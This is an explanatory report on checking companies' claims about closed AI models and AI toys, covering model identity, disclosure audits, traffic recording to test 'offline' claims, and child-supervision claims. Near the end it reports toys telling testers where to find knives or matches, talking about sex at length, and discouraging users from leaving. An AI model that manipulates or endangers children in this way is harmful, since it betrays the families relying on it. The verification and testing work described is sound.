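# Verifying Safety and Deployment Claims About Closed-Weight AI Models

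## What companies claim about closed models, and what their documents let a reader check

A closed-weight AI model is one whose maker keeps its weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internals or copy it. Everyone else can only use it through an app, a device or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

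In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that customers have only the provider's word for which model ran and how much text it processed. Companies make similar claims about the safeguards around a model, where a user's data go, or who uses the product. All of these are deployment claims, which concern how a model runs in the world, and a high benchmark score has no bearing on them.

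*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or describing what a model or a company is like. For example, a toy maker might claim on the box that its talking toy runs offline, and on its website that children use the toy only with an adult supervising. A school, a shop or a regulator might want to verify both claims.

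### Five kinds of claim

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which model answers | "Your requests go to the full version of our newest model" |
| Configuration | Which guardrails (filters or rules around the model) are on | "The self-harm filter is on for every account" |
| Data flow | What leaves the device or the server | "This product runs offline" |
| Use | Who uses it, and under what supervision | "Children use this only with an adult supervising" |
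| Negative | What does not exist or never happens | "We keep no recordings, hold no other copy and never train on your data" |

These kinds of claims overlap. For example, "runs offline" describes a data flow and also makes a negative claim, that no data ever leave by any route.

Secret weights obstruct some of these checks and are irrelevant to others. They obstruct identity checks most. Zhou and colleagues give the identity claim an exact form. Let S(x) be the distribution of responses that the service actually produces for a request x, and M\*(x) the distribution that the promised model would produce under the published settings. The claim holds if, for every request in the agreed workload,

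D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D is an agreed measure of the distance between two distributions and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. An outsider can sample S(x) by sending requests. To sample M\*(x) independently, the outsider needs the weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Gao and colleagues, whose audit Zhou and colleagues report, could make the comparison in mid-2024 for 31 endpoints (service addresses) run by nine commercial providers. Eleven endpoints gave responses that differed in distribution from those of Meta's weights. A customer of a closed model has no such reference and can only compare the service with its own past answers, which may show that something changed but not which model was there to begin with.

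Configuration claims depend less on the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed adjustments that providers make to a model's output, argues that outputs alone cannot generally show which part of the system produced a given behaviour. For example, a refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and a checker mainly needs the settings and software running on the server to tell which. Brundage and colleagues also note that a developer may give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, or keep a dangerous system for internal use, and that tests of the public product would miss these.

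The weights hardly matter for checking claims about data flow and use. If the toy's maker published them, the parent still wouldn't know whether recordings leave the house or whether an adult is in the room. According to Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) in *Don't Trust the Process*, companies commonly justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Trade secrecy is a serious objection to handing over weights, but a much weaker one to showing someone how long the server keeps recordings of a child's voice.

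Negative claims are also hard to verify, because they cover things the company may not have disclosed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with treaties on large-scale computing, separates checking that declared uses of computers comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The same division applies to a company that promises to delete recordings. An inspector can look at the storage system the company points to and find it empty, but examining that system can't show whether a second one exists.

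### Provers, verifiers and access

The party that makes a claim is called the prover, and the party that checks it is called the verifier. The terms come from cryptography, where a prover may want to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) applies them to a company that wants to show that its model is accurate or fair on a given test set but will not reveal the model because of privacy and competition.

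With real products, it isn't always clear who the prover is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends queries. The toy company may be a deployer that rents its model from a developer, in which case its promise about data retention partly repeats the developer's. A deployer can also lie about which model it runs. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in service, and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Looking from the customer's side, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that none of the cryptographic or hardware protections they reviewed works against a provider that refuses to take part. These include remote attestation, in which hardware signs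 a description of the software it is running.

What a verifier can find out also depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the verifier send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.
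- White-box access covers the whole model, including its internal activity and the ability to train it further.

This scale describes access to the model, but deployment claims often depend on other information. Charnock and colleagues treat information about deployment settings and safeguards separately from model access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigating AI systems after an incident, uses "grey-box" differently, to describe an investigator who has the server logs, the operator's standing instructions to the model, the records of its actions and the configuration, but no weights. If the logs are complete, that investigator can check a claim about retention or filters better than a researcher who has all the weights but no logs.

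### Refuting a claim and establishing it

A thousand supervised sessions would not prove that children use the toy only under supervision, because one child talking to it alone would disprove it. The same is true of any claim that contains "only", "never" or "every", and most of the examples in the table contain or imply such a word.

For claims about how often something goes wrong, there is a simple rule for what a run of clean tests is worth. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction f of interactions. One test misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding the fault at least once is therefore

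1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1% and n at 300, this comes to 95.1%. So 300 clean tests only just rule out a 1% fault rate at the usual 95% confidence level, and they provide little evidence about rarer faults.

| True fault rate | Chance that 300 tests all come back clean | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 29,956 |

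If n tests find no faults, the fault rate f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the chance of n clean tests, (1 − f)ⁿ, falls to 5% when nf is close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a product handling a million conversations a day would have 5,700 bad ones daily.

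The formula assumes independent tests, but testers often write ten variations on one prompt. If the answers within each group of ten have a correlation of just 0.1, then by the standard correction Kaur uses, 300 tests provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. A tester who steers a single conversation for a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Tests also have to resemble real use. Three hundred polite conversations typed by adults, for example, are weak evidence of how a model will behave with a six-year-old. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Unless there is some reason to think the tests are like real use, finding no faults in them puts no upper limit on the fault rate in use.

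A clean test run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the question is whether a model's fault rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure in the same number of prompts. Both results favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five failures. The wording of a company's claim therefore matters, because one failure disproves a claim that the model "never" fails but may support a claim that it "rarely" does.

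### What published documents support

The evidence that is easiest to get is what companies publish. A model card describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. A system card does the same for the model and its safeguards together. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, called on developers and deployers to publish more about their systems and how they are used, including reports of harmful incidents. It quotes a commenter who named the lack of a standard reporting framework as one of the greatest barriers to accountability.

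Two studies at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, measured how much of the published material a reader could check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. A reader could validate 21% of the claims, about 13, using only the information released with them. The rest aren't necessarily false, but a reader couldn't validate them, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or the reader had no access to the context in which the company ran the test. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and its sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were chosen at random, the true share of claims a reader could validate could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

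*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported (with an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%), 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Hugging Face mainly hosts models whose weights anyone can download, so these figures describe closed models only loosely. If anything, they suggest that publishing weights doesn't by itself produce well-supported claims. The gap between 21% and 38.1% doesn't show a difference between companies, because "well supported" is a looser test than "directly verifiable"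 and the documents were of different kinds.

Companies could supply much of the missing detail with little effort. Kaur searched nine public disclosures on frontier models for the numbers of failures and tests, both of which the sampling rule requires, and found both for only one result. That result seems to come from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur discusses at length. In that test, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

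*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* graded 16 companies on what they had disclosed about eight promises made in 2023. The average score was 52% overall and 17% on securing model weights, where 11 companies got zero. These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it in public could still score zero.

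A check can also give a policy too much credit for containing the expected words. *ChildAI-Gov* (2026) used an automated system to assess 57 policies from education-technology companies against standards for children's digital rights. It rated 33 non-compliant, 24 partly compliant and none fully compliant. One mid-range policy scored 6 out of 10 for transparency on a check for expected vocabulary, but 1 when a language model judged whether a child could understand the disclosures. The assessment covers only the text of the policies, so even full marks would not show that a product does what its policy promises.

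Documents cannot confirm either claim about the toy, but they can disprove one. If the maker's own privacy policy describes sending voice recordings to a cloud service, the "offline" claim on the box is false, and no laboratory test is needed to show it. A policy that mentions no such transfer is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, so they argue for auditors with access to confidential material.

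A reader can also use the documents to work out exactly what a company is claiming. "Children use this only with an adult supervising" might be a rule in the terms of service, a restriction the software enforces, or a statement of fact about what happens in people's homes. A parent can easily confirm that the rule exists, but learns almost nothing from it about whether children are actually supervised. "Runs offline" might still allow an internet connection during set-up, for software updates, or for a few features that need a server. Someone with the device and control of its network connection could try to refute a more specific claim, such as "after set-up, with every feature switched on, the device sends no data over any network".

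## Recording network traffic to test claims of offline or local operation

"Offline" on a toy's box could mean at least four things, and a device can be offline in one sense but not another. For example, a talking toy might answer questions with the Wi-Fi off, then upload a log of those questions once the Wi-Fi comes back.

| Claim | How to test it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| It works with no connection | Cut every connection and try every feature | A feature stops working |
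| It sends nothing while in use | Record its traffic during use, and again after reconnecting it | Data about that use going to any server |
| It sends usage data but no content | Compare the traffic with what people said and did, and decrypt it if possible | Speech, pictures or transcripts in the traffic |
| It never connects, even for updates | Record from the first time it is switched on, for weeks, and check the hardware for radios | Any connection at all |

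Content here means what people say to the device, type into it or show to its camera. Usage data are records of how they use it, such as when they switched it on. Makers of AI products also use the terms "local" and "on-device", which usually describe where the model runs. A product described this way may still send data off the device, for example if the model runs entirely on a phone but the app sends the results elsewhere.

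### Disconnecting the device

The simplest test takes a few minutes. The tester sets up the toy, switches off the router and any paired phone, and tries each feature. If the toy can still hold an open-ended conversation, a model must be running inside it.

Recording network traffic would settle a disagreement about the toys made by Curio, which sells talking plush characters. A University of Washington article describes them as having "onboard AI models". According to Curio's help page, the toy encrypts the audio it picks up and sends it over Wi-Fi to the company's servers, where a language model produces the reply. A reviewer for Tom's Guide, in *This AI voice toy belongs on your kid's holiday wish list*, warned parents about the occasional "I can't connect to the internet" moment with one of the toys, which fits Curio's account.

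A device that sends nothing during a test may still store data and send it later. Isabel Wagner, a professor of computer security at the University of Basel, raised this possibility about the Toniebox, an audio player for small children (Jacobs, 2024, *How smart toys spy on kids*). She suggested that a Toniebox used offline could store what it collects and transmit it the next time a parent connects it to download a story. Her group also noticed that log data regularly vanished from a toy that uses ChatGPT, probably because the toy deletes its local copy after sending it.

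### Recording the traffic

To find out what a device sends, a tester needs to control the network it uses. A basic test has six steps:

1. Set up a separate Wi-Fi network on a router or laptop, and start recording before switching the device on for the first time. Wireshark, a free program, can record each packet (the small unit in which data travel), with its time, size and destination.
2. Leave the device on but untouched for a few days, to see what it sends when idle.
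3. Use it on a written schedule, noting the time of every question and button press.
4. Disconnect it, use it for an hour, reconnect it and record what it sends. Then repeat this with an hour of disconnected idleness. Any extra data after the first hour probably concern its use.
5. List the servers it contacted, who owns them, and how much data went to each. Devices usually look up a server's address by name before connecting, and these lookups are often unencrypted.
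6. Repeat the test with different settings and after each software update, and write down the version number every time.

Filming the device while recording its traffic also helps. For example, a tester could check whether a toy sends audio only while its "listening" light is on. The Mon(IoT)r Lab at Northeastern University, whose work on smart speakers appears in Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale*, measures network traffic together with the visual signals that devices emit.

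A router records only the traffic that passes through it. The Markup's *We Tested Kids' Smart Toys for Privacy. Here's How You Can Too* (2024) explains that a Bluetooth toy sends its data to a phone, which may forward it over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. For these toys, The Markup tells testers to use a man-in-the-middle proxy, a program that sits between the phone and the internet. The tester installs the proxy's certificate on the phone so that the proxy can decrypt and record the traffic before sending it on. Some apps accept only their maker's certificate, so reading their traffic takes further work. A device with its own mobile connection bypasses both the router and the phone, so the tester also has to find out which radios it contains.

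### Examining the software and the storage

Inspecting a device's firmware (its built-in software) and companion app can reveal destinations that never appeared during the recording. *Security and Privacy Analyses of Internet of Things Children's Toys* (2018) found code libraries from Google Analytics and Crashlytics, which report app usage and crashes, in the source code of all three toys it examined. Two of the three also contained Yahoo's Flurry Analytics. Cybernews examined ten Android companion apps for AI toys and found third-party trackers in seven, according to WireByte's *AI Toys for Kids Exposed to Data Risks* (2026). A tracker in the code shows only that the app could send data to that company, so the tester still needs a recording to find out whether it does and what it sends.

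Storage can provide a separate check on claims of local AI, because the model has to fit on the device. A language model with a billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 500 megabytes. Gemini Nano, the model that Chrome runs on users' computers, can take up to 4 gigabytes, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. If a toy has only 16 megabytes of storage but converses freely on any subject, its replies are almost certainly generated elsewhere.

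### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Most devices encrypt their traffic, so a recording at the router shows where each message went, when, and roughly how large it was, but not its contents.

For *AI-powered smart toys* (2024), Pavliv, Akbari and Wagner studied Curio's Grok, a plush toy unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. They connected the toy to a Wi-Fi hotspot, talked to it, and recorded its traffic with Wireshark and the sound in the room with an audio program. The toy encrypted everything it sent, but it sent about 32.4 kilobytes per second, or about 117 megabytes an hour, for as long as it was switched on, without waiting for a wake word. That is close to the rate of uncompressed speech, which is 32 kilobytes per second at 16,000 two-byte samples per second.

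The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that the toy could be used for audio surveillance of its surroundings, but nothing stronger. A steady stream of data at the expected rate is strong evidence of continuous audio, but they couldn't decrypt it to confirm. Curio promised in its policy to delete audio promptly after transcribing it and to delete transcripts after 90 days. Network traffic recorded in a home can't confirm either, because any deletion would happen after the data had left the home.

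The Grok toy also shows a weakness in comparing idle periods with active ones. A device that sends audio all the time produces much the same traffic whether or not anyone is talking. Looking only for differences would miss the constant transmission, but the total volume of traffic would reveal it.

Low volume is much weaker evidence that a device sends no content. An hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of text. A toy that transcribed speech itself and uploaded only the transcript would send about one two-thousandth as much data as the Grok toy did. A file that small could easily be mistaken for a usage report or a check for updates. Low traffic volume can therefore nearly rule out continuous video or uncompressed audio, but not text.

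The timing of traffic can sometimes indicate where a toy's answers are produced. If the toy sends a short burst of data after each question and receives data from the same server just before it answers, the server is probably producing the answers. The times also show when someone is playing with the toy, but not whether an adult is in the room.

With enough effort, researchers can sometimes infer what a chatbot said, and which model it uses, from encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually stream an answer in pieces, and packet sizes can reveal the length of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unauthorised AI programs on office computers, reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. It also cites a large benchmark in which traffic identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged equally over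 the models). *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) adds that replacing model and provider names in a published dataset with neutral labels doesn't remove this information.

These methods would be hard to use on a new toy, because they need classifiers trained on examples from each product and provider, and their results are probabilities. They aren't needed to test a claim that a device sends nothing, however, since any traffic from the device disproves the claim.

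### What tests of toys have found

*No Transparency for Smart Toys* (2024), by Feldbusch, Pavliv and colleagues, examined the security and privacy of twelve toys, including the Toniebox and the Tiptoi, which look similar but handle data differently. The Toniebox, which plays a story when a child puts a figurine on top, records when the child starts it, which figurine the child used, and where the child stops or skips, and sends this record to the manufacturer. The Tiptoi, a pen that reads picture books aloud, keeps no record of how a child uses it, and its charging station only downloads audio files for products the family has bought. Jacobs reports that neither the Toniebox nor the Tiptoi station encrypted its traffic securely, so a toy with weak encryption doesn't necessarily collect data about how a child uses it.

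The Toniebox's log contains none of the child's speech, but it shows which stories a child likes and when the child listens to them. The researchers call this behavioural profiling and found it to be widespread among the twelve toys. A maker that says "We collect only usage data" can therefore be telling the truth and still mislead parents, so a tester should report the actual fields where possible. The researchers also asked the companies for the data they held, as European law entitles people to do, but most requests went unanswered.

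Other audits have looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the security firm 7ASecurity to hack ten popular connected toys, including the Toniebox, the Miko Mini robot and two children's smartwatches. The firm found widespread weaknesses and warned that strangers could use many of the toys to spy on families, manipulate what children hear or see, or expose sensitive data. These findings are only indirect evidence about whether a maker describes its data flows truthfully, because a company can give an honest description of a poorly protected system. Several of the ten toys, including a puzzle cube, a paper aeroplane and a robotic ball, work through a phone or tablet, so a recording of the toy's own Wi-Fi traffic could be empty.

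Recording traffic from another robot, the Miko 3, helped uncover a problem on the company's servers. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko in December 2025 with questions about privacy, and after the company replied, their staff recorded a robot's communications. In a second letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the senators wrote that Miko had left what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses open to the public. Anyone could download the robot's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children going back to December 2025.

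The files didn't contain the children's own voices, although a reply can reveal a lot about what the child asked. Miko's disputed promise was to collect no more data than it needed, not to work offline. The exposed files show that the company stored replies and failed to protect them, but they don't show everything the robot sends. The staff had also noticed that the robot contacted Miko's servers very often, but encryption evidently limited what they could learn about this traffic. To find out what data the toys send back, the senators asked Miko for documentation of the interface and a complete example session with the transport encryption removed. An independent tester can ask for the same records, but the company has little reason to agree.

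### The eufy cameras

The most detailed public example of a refuted local-storage claim is eufy, the electronics company Anker's brand of home security cameras. Eufy's website promised that users' data would be stored locally and that footage "never leaves the safety of your home", as quoted in Techdirt's *Anker Tries To Bullshit The Verge About Security Problems* (2022). It also promised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the user's own devices decrypt the video.

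In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore published evidence against both promises. The cameras were uploading thumbnail images of faces, along with user information, to eufy's cloud servers even though cloud storage was off. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review*, the images remained accessible after the user deleted the footage from the app. 9to5Google reported that the news site Android Central had replicated the problem on different equipment, a EufyCam 3 with its base station.

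Anker also broke its encryption promise. Moore and a second researcher reported that anyone with the right web address could watch a camera's live stream without a password in VLC, a free video player. An Anker spokesperson told the technology news site The Verge that "it is not possible to start a stream and watch live footage" in such a player. The Verge then confirmed that it was possible in *Anker's Eufy lied to us about the security of its security cameras* (2022). The Verge later reported that eufy had deleted ten privacy promises from its site instead of answering questions. By the end of January 2023, Anker had admitted that the cameras did not provide the promised end-to-end encryption, according to MacRumors' *Anker Admits Eufy Cameras Did Not Offer End-to-End Encryption as Promised* (2023).

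Moore's disclosure also prompted an investigation by New York's attorney general, which ended in January 2025 with a $450,000 settlement paid by three companies that distribute eufy products. *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces much of the announcement. Investigators found that part of the connection was sometimes unencrypted, and that a stranger might have been able to work out a stream's address without getting it from the user. The companies missed these faults because they had no adequate process for testing their own safeguards. They must now show regularly that the products' developer encrypts video and tests for vulnerabilities.

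The law firm Hunton's list of findings from the investigation covers only encryption, open streams and missing tests. The settlement is therefore good official confirmation that the encryption promise was false, but the evidence on local storage comes mainly from Moore and those who repeated the tests. That evidence is still strong, and the company now states that thumbnail notifications involve a brief upload, even for customers with no cloud subscription.

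The settlement came more than two years after the disclosure. The distributors had sold more than 100,000 eufy devices from 2018 to January 2023, according to Russell, so the payment came to less than $4.50 per device.

Mozilla's reviewer later recorded the traffic of a newer model, the S350, which eufy says performs facial recognition entirely on the device. In privacy mode, the camera turns away and switches off its lens and microphone. It continued to contact Amazon's cloud servers in this mode but did not appear to send video or audio. It also looked up the address of Facebook's servers, although neither the camera nor the app has any obvious connection with Facebook. The reviewer suggested that a Facebook code library might be responsible but found no documentation of one. The recorded traffic seems to support a claim that the S350 sends no footage in privacy mode, but it clearly contradicts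 a claim that the camera makes no connections.

### How much silence is worth

One unexpected upload was enough to refute eufy's promise, but a recording with no uploads covers only the days, settings and software version the tester tried. On the S350, for example, a tester who chose text-only notifications would see no thumbnail uploads.

The length of the recording matters too. Suppose a device sends a report every T days, and a tester who doesn't know the schedule records for t days. If t is shorter than T, the chance of catching a report is

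t / T.

A week of recording has a 23% chance of catching a monthly upload. Recording for a full month would catch it if the schedule is regular. But some uploads depend on an event, such as a crash or full storage, that the tester may never trigger. The rule of three doesn't help much either, because it assumes independent tests, and seven days in a row without an upload on the same device and software are hardly independent.

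A software update can also make an old result irrelevant, so a useful report of a clean test states its limits, as in "With firmware 3.2, every feature on and 30 days of recording, the toy contacted no server." This would be decent evidence for a parent who owns that version and can refuse updates, but it would be little evidence about the version the maker ships next year.

Removing a device's ability to send data gives stronger assurance. If a toy has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile radio and no network socket, it cannot upload anything by itself, and a technician can open it to confirm that these parts are absent. Blocking a device at the router gives some of the same benefit. Mozilla's reviewer recommends this for the eufy S350 camera and reports that it doesn't disable the camera completely. If the camera can't send data another way, such as through the phone app, the user then relies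 on the router instead of on eufy's promise.

### Products sold as running AI on the device

No published traffic test from 2026 appears to cover an AI product sold as working entirely offline. The closest evidence concerns phones, computers and browsers that combine local models with cloud services.

Yoav Magid, a researcher at the security firm Lumia, examined what Apple's assistant Siri sends to the company's servers. According to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling* (2025), when a user asked about the weather, Siri reported to Apple which weather apps were on the device. Every request included the user's location, whether or not it was relevant. Siri also sent Apple the text of dictated WhatsApp messages, even after the user turned off the setting that lets Siri learn from an app. Magid's slides, *AppleStorm* (2025), classify a calculator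 request as a cloud request and sending a message as an on-device one, but list the user's active apps among the data sent when sending a message.

Apple disputed that any of this violated users' privacy and said its policies already disclosed it. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Apple explained that this is expected behaviour for apps that use its Siri extension system, and that Apple keeps no transcript unless the user opts in. The dispute is therefore mostly about what Apple had promised. Traffic recordings can show that a message went to a server, but not whether a reasonable customer would have expected it.

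Documents provide even less evidence. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, used public documentation to audit four systems, including Apple's on-device models, Google's Gemini Nano on Android and Microsoft's Recall. They argue that local processing reduces exposure to remote servers but doesn't ensure privacy when an assistant can combine data from several apps, keep what it derives from them, or take actions. The documents described each system's boundaries in rough terms but did not make clear how data and permissions cross them during a task. Both authors work at Google, which makes Gemini Nano.

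In Chrome 147, the settings page described AI models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". The German technology site heise online confirmed that Chrome 148 had dropped those words. The site suggested that Google might want the option of adding results from cloud models, or might be preparing for a feature that lets websites use the local model. Google has separately said that Gemini Nano provides scam detection and tools for developers without sending data to the cloud.

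The deletion doesn't show that Chrome 148 sends anything new, or that the sentence in Chrome 147 was false. *Google quietly removes on-device AI privacy claim*, a post on the privacy blog That Privacy Guy, called on Google to publish evidence for every build of Chrome that has included the model. An outsider could try to gather some of this evidence by installing the old versions and recording their traffic. But Chrome contacts Google for many other reasons, so the tester would have to work out which encrypted connections, if any, carried data from the model.

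## Test conversations and test sign-ups: checking claims about children's use

Testing the claim "children use this only with an adult supervising" takes methods other than traffic recordings, which can't show who is playing with a toy. It helps to split the claim into five smaller ones. A tester can check part of each by setting up the toy and talking to it.

| Part of the claim | What a tester can observe | What depends on the home or classroom |
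|---|---|---|
| The company knows the user's age | Whether set-up asks for an age, and whether it accepts a false one | Who is actually talking to the toy |
| A parent consented | Whether the toy collects anything before someone consents | Whether that person was the parent and understood the terms |
| An adult is present or gets an alert | Whether risky test conversations trigger an alert, and how soon | Whether an adult is in the room or reads the alert |
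| The controls work | What the toy does with each control switched on | Whether families switch them on |
| The content suits the child's age | The toy's replies in test conversations | What children really talk to it about |

The right-hand column lists facts about families, which no one can learn from the model's weights. Of the five parts, only an adult's presence is supervision in the ordinary sense. A child could use a toy alone every day even if it had the other four: a verified account, a parent's consent, reliable controls and suitable content.

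### Age, consent and an adult in the room

Sellers' statements about a toy's age range sometimes conflict, and an age label that the seller's marketing contradicts is no evidence of who uses the toy. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology, describes toys labelled 13+ whose advertising features children aged three to eight.

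The age on an account is also weak evidence of the user's real age. Common Sense Media tested three toys using child accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13, so those ages were evidently whatever someone had typed in.

A toy could try to tell from the voice whether a child or an adult is speaking. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge study in which researchers watched 14 young children and their parents play with Gabbo, a talking plush toy made by Curio. The toy could not always tell parent from child when they played together. The study looked at social play rather than supervision, and the report gives no error rate. Still, a toy that confuses the two speakers can't reliably detect that an adult has joined in, let alone that one is sitting quietly nearby.

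Testers can partly check whether companies get consent. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13. A tester can take a new toy out of its box, talk to it before completing any consent step, and record whether it sends any data. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), two US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI toys, citing an audit by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, that found instances of toys collecting data without consent.

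The people whose consent is needed for a toy's recordings depend on when its microphone is on. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy-safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), tested four AI toys and found three ways of recording. One toy records only while the user holds down a button. Another starts at a wake word and continues for ten seconds after the user stops speaking. A third listens all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined a nearby conversation. A parent who consents for one child can't consent for a visiting friend whose voice the third toy also picks up.

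Outside evaluators can't observe whether an adult is present when a child uses an AI toy at home, but they can survey parents. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) describes a poll of 1,004 parents of children aged eight and under, commissioned by Common Sense Media and carried out in the first week of December 2025. Of the parents whose children used AI toys, 33% were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. A parent who had sat through every session would usually know, so this is evidence against any claim that children use such toys only under supervision. The evidence is indirect, because some parents may have been in the room without listening closely, or may have been unsure what counts as inappropriate. The figure also comes from only the part of the sample whose children had such a toy.

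A more direct survey would ask a random sample of owners about the last time their child used the toy and who else was there. Some parents would probably say they were present when they weren't, so reports that the child was alone would be more convincing.

### Whether the controls and alerts work

Controls are easier to test because a company usually says exactly what each one does. Ropet, which makes a robotic pet called Kamomo, says that its Minor Mode prevents the toy from taking new photos. Daily Voice reports that PIRG switched the mode on in its 2026 tests, but the toy still took photos of a researcher. One photo is enough to refute the claim as Ropet worded it. It doesn't show how often the control fails or why, and Ropet could fix the fault in an update soon after the test.

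Some controls depend less on software. Miko said its robots have a physical shutter that blocks the camera (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*), which a parent can check by looking. In 2026 PIRG's researchers noted that parents can also switch off the Miko 3's chatbot feature entirely. Parents could test the switch by trying a few times to start an open-ended conversation.

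A parent who can't be present might rely on reading the conversation afterwards. Curio, for example, encourages parents to monitor conversations in its app. At the time of Common Sense Media's tests, Curio's Grem and the toy Bondu provided written transcripts, but the Miko 3 did not, so the researchers had to record their own sessions with it. They also found that "parental insights", automatic assessments of a child's development, were frequently inaccurate. Transcripts are therefore better evidence than summaries, although a tester should compare them with an independent recording to check that they are complete.

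Alerts to parents need a different test because they can miss a dangerous conversation or go off during a harmless one. A tester can run a set of risky conversations and a larger set of ordinary ones, then count the errors in each and time the alerts. If the alerts caught all of 60 independent risky conversations, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 5%.

The rate of false alarms matters just as much, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and a system catches 90% of these but also raises an alert for 2% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, parents would get 90 genuine alerts and 1,998 false ones, or about 22 false alarms for each real one. Many parents would stop reading the alerts, and few adults would respond to the genuine ones. The company could still truthfully advertise that its system catches 90% of risky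 conversations.

Age prediction, in which software guesses a user's age from what they type or how they behave, also has two error rates. If 95% of a chatbot's users are adults, a system that classifies everyone as an adult is 95% accurate but misses every child. A company that claims to keep children off its service should therefore publish the share of children its system mistakes for adults and the share of adults it mistakes for children, and explain how it established their true ages. OpenAI has said that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help ensure that products built on its models don't harm minors, but its statement to PIRG gave neither error rate.

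### What the toys said in PIRG's tests

PIRG's 2025 report covered FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear, Curio's Grok, Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3. The researchers talked to the toys about sex and dangerous objects, said they had to leave, and looked for parental controls. They found that the makers had clearly added guardrails, but these varied in quality and sometimes broke down completely. Some toys told the researchers where to find matches or knives, and two discouraged them from leaving.

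Kumma did worst. When the researchers brought up sex, it talked about the subject at length and introduced ideas they hadn't mentioned. This partly answers the objection that the adult testers had led the toy into saying what they wanted to hear.

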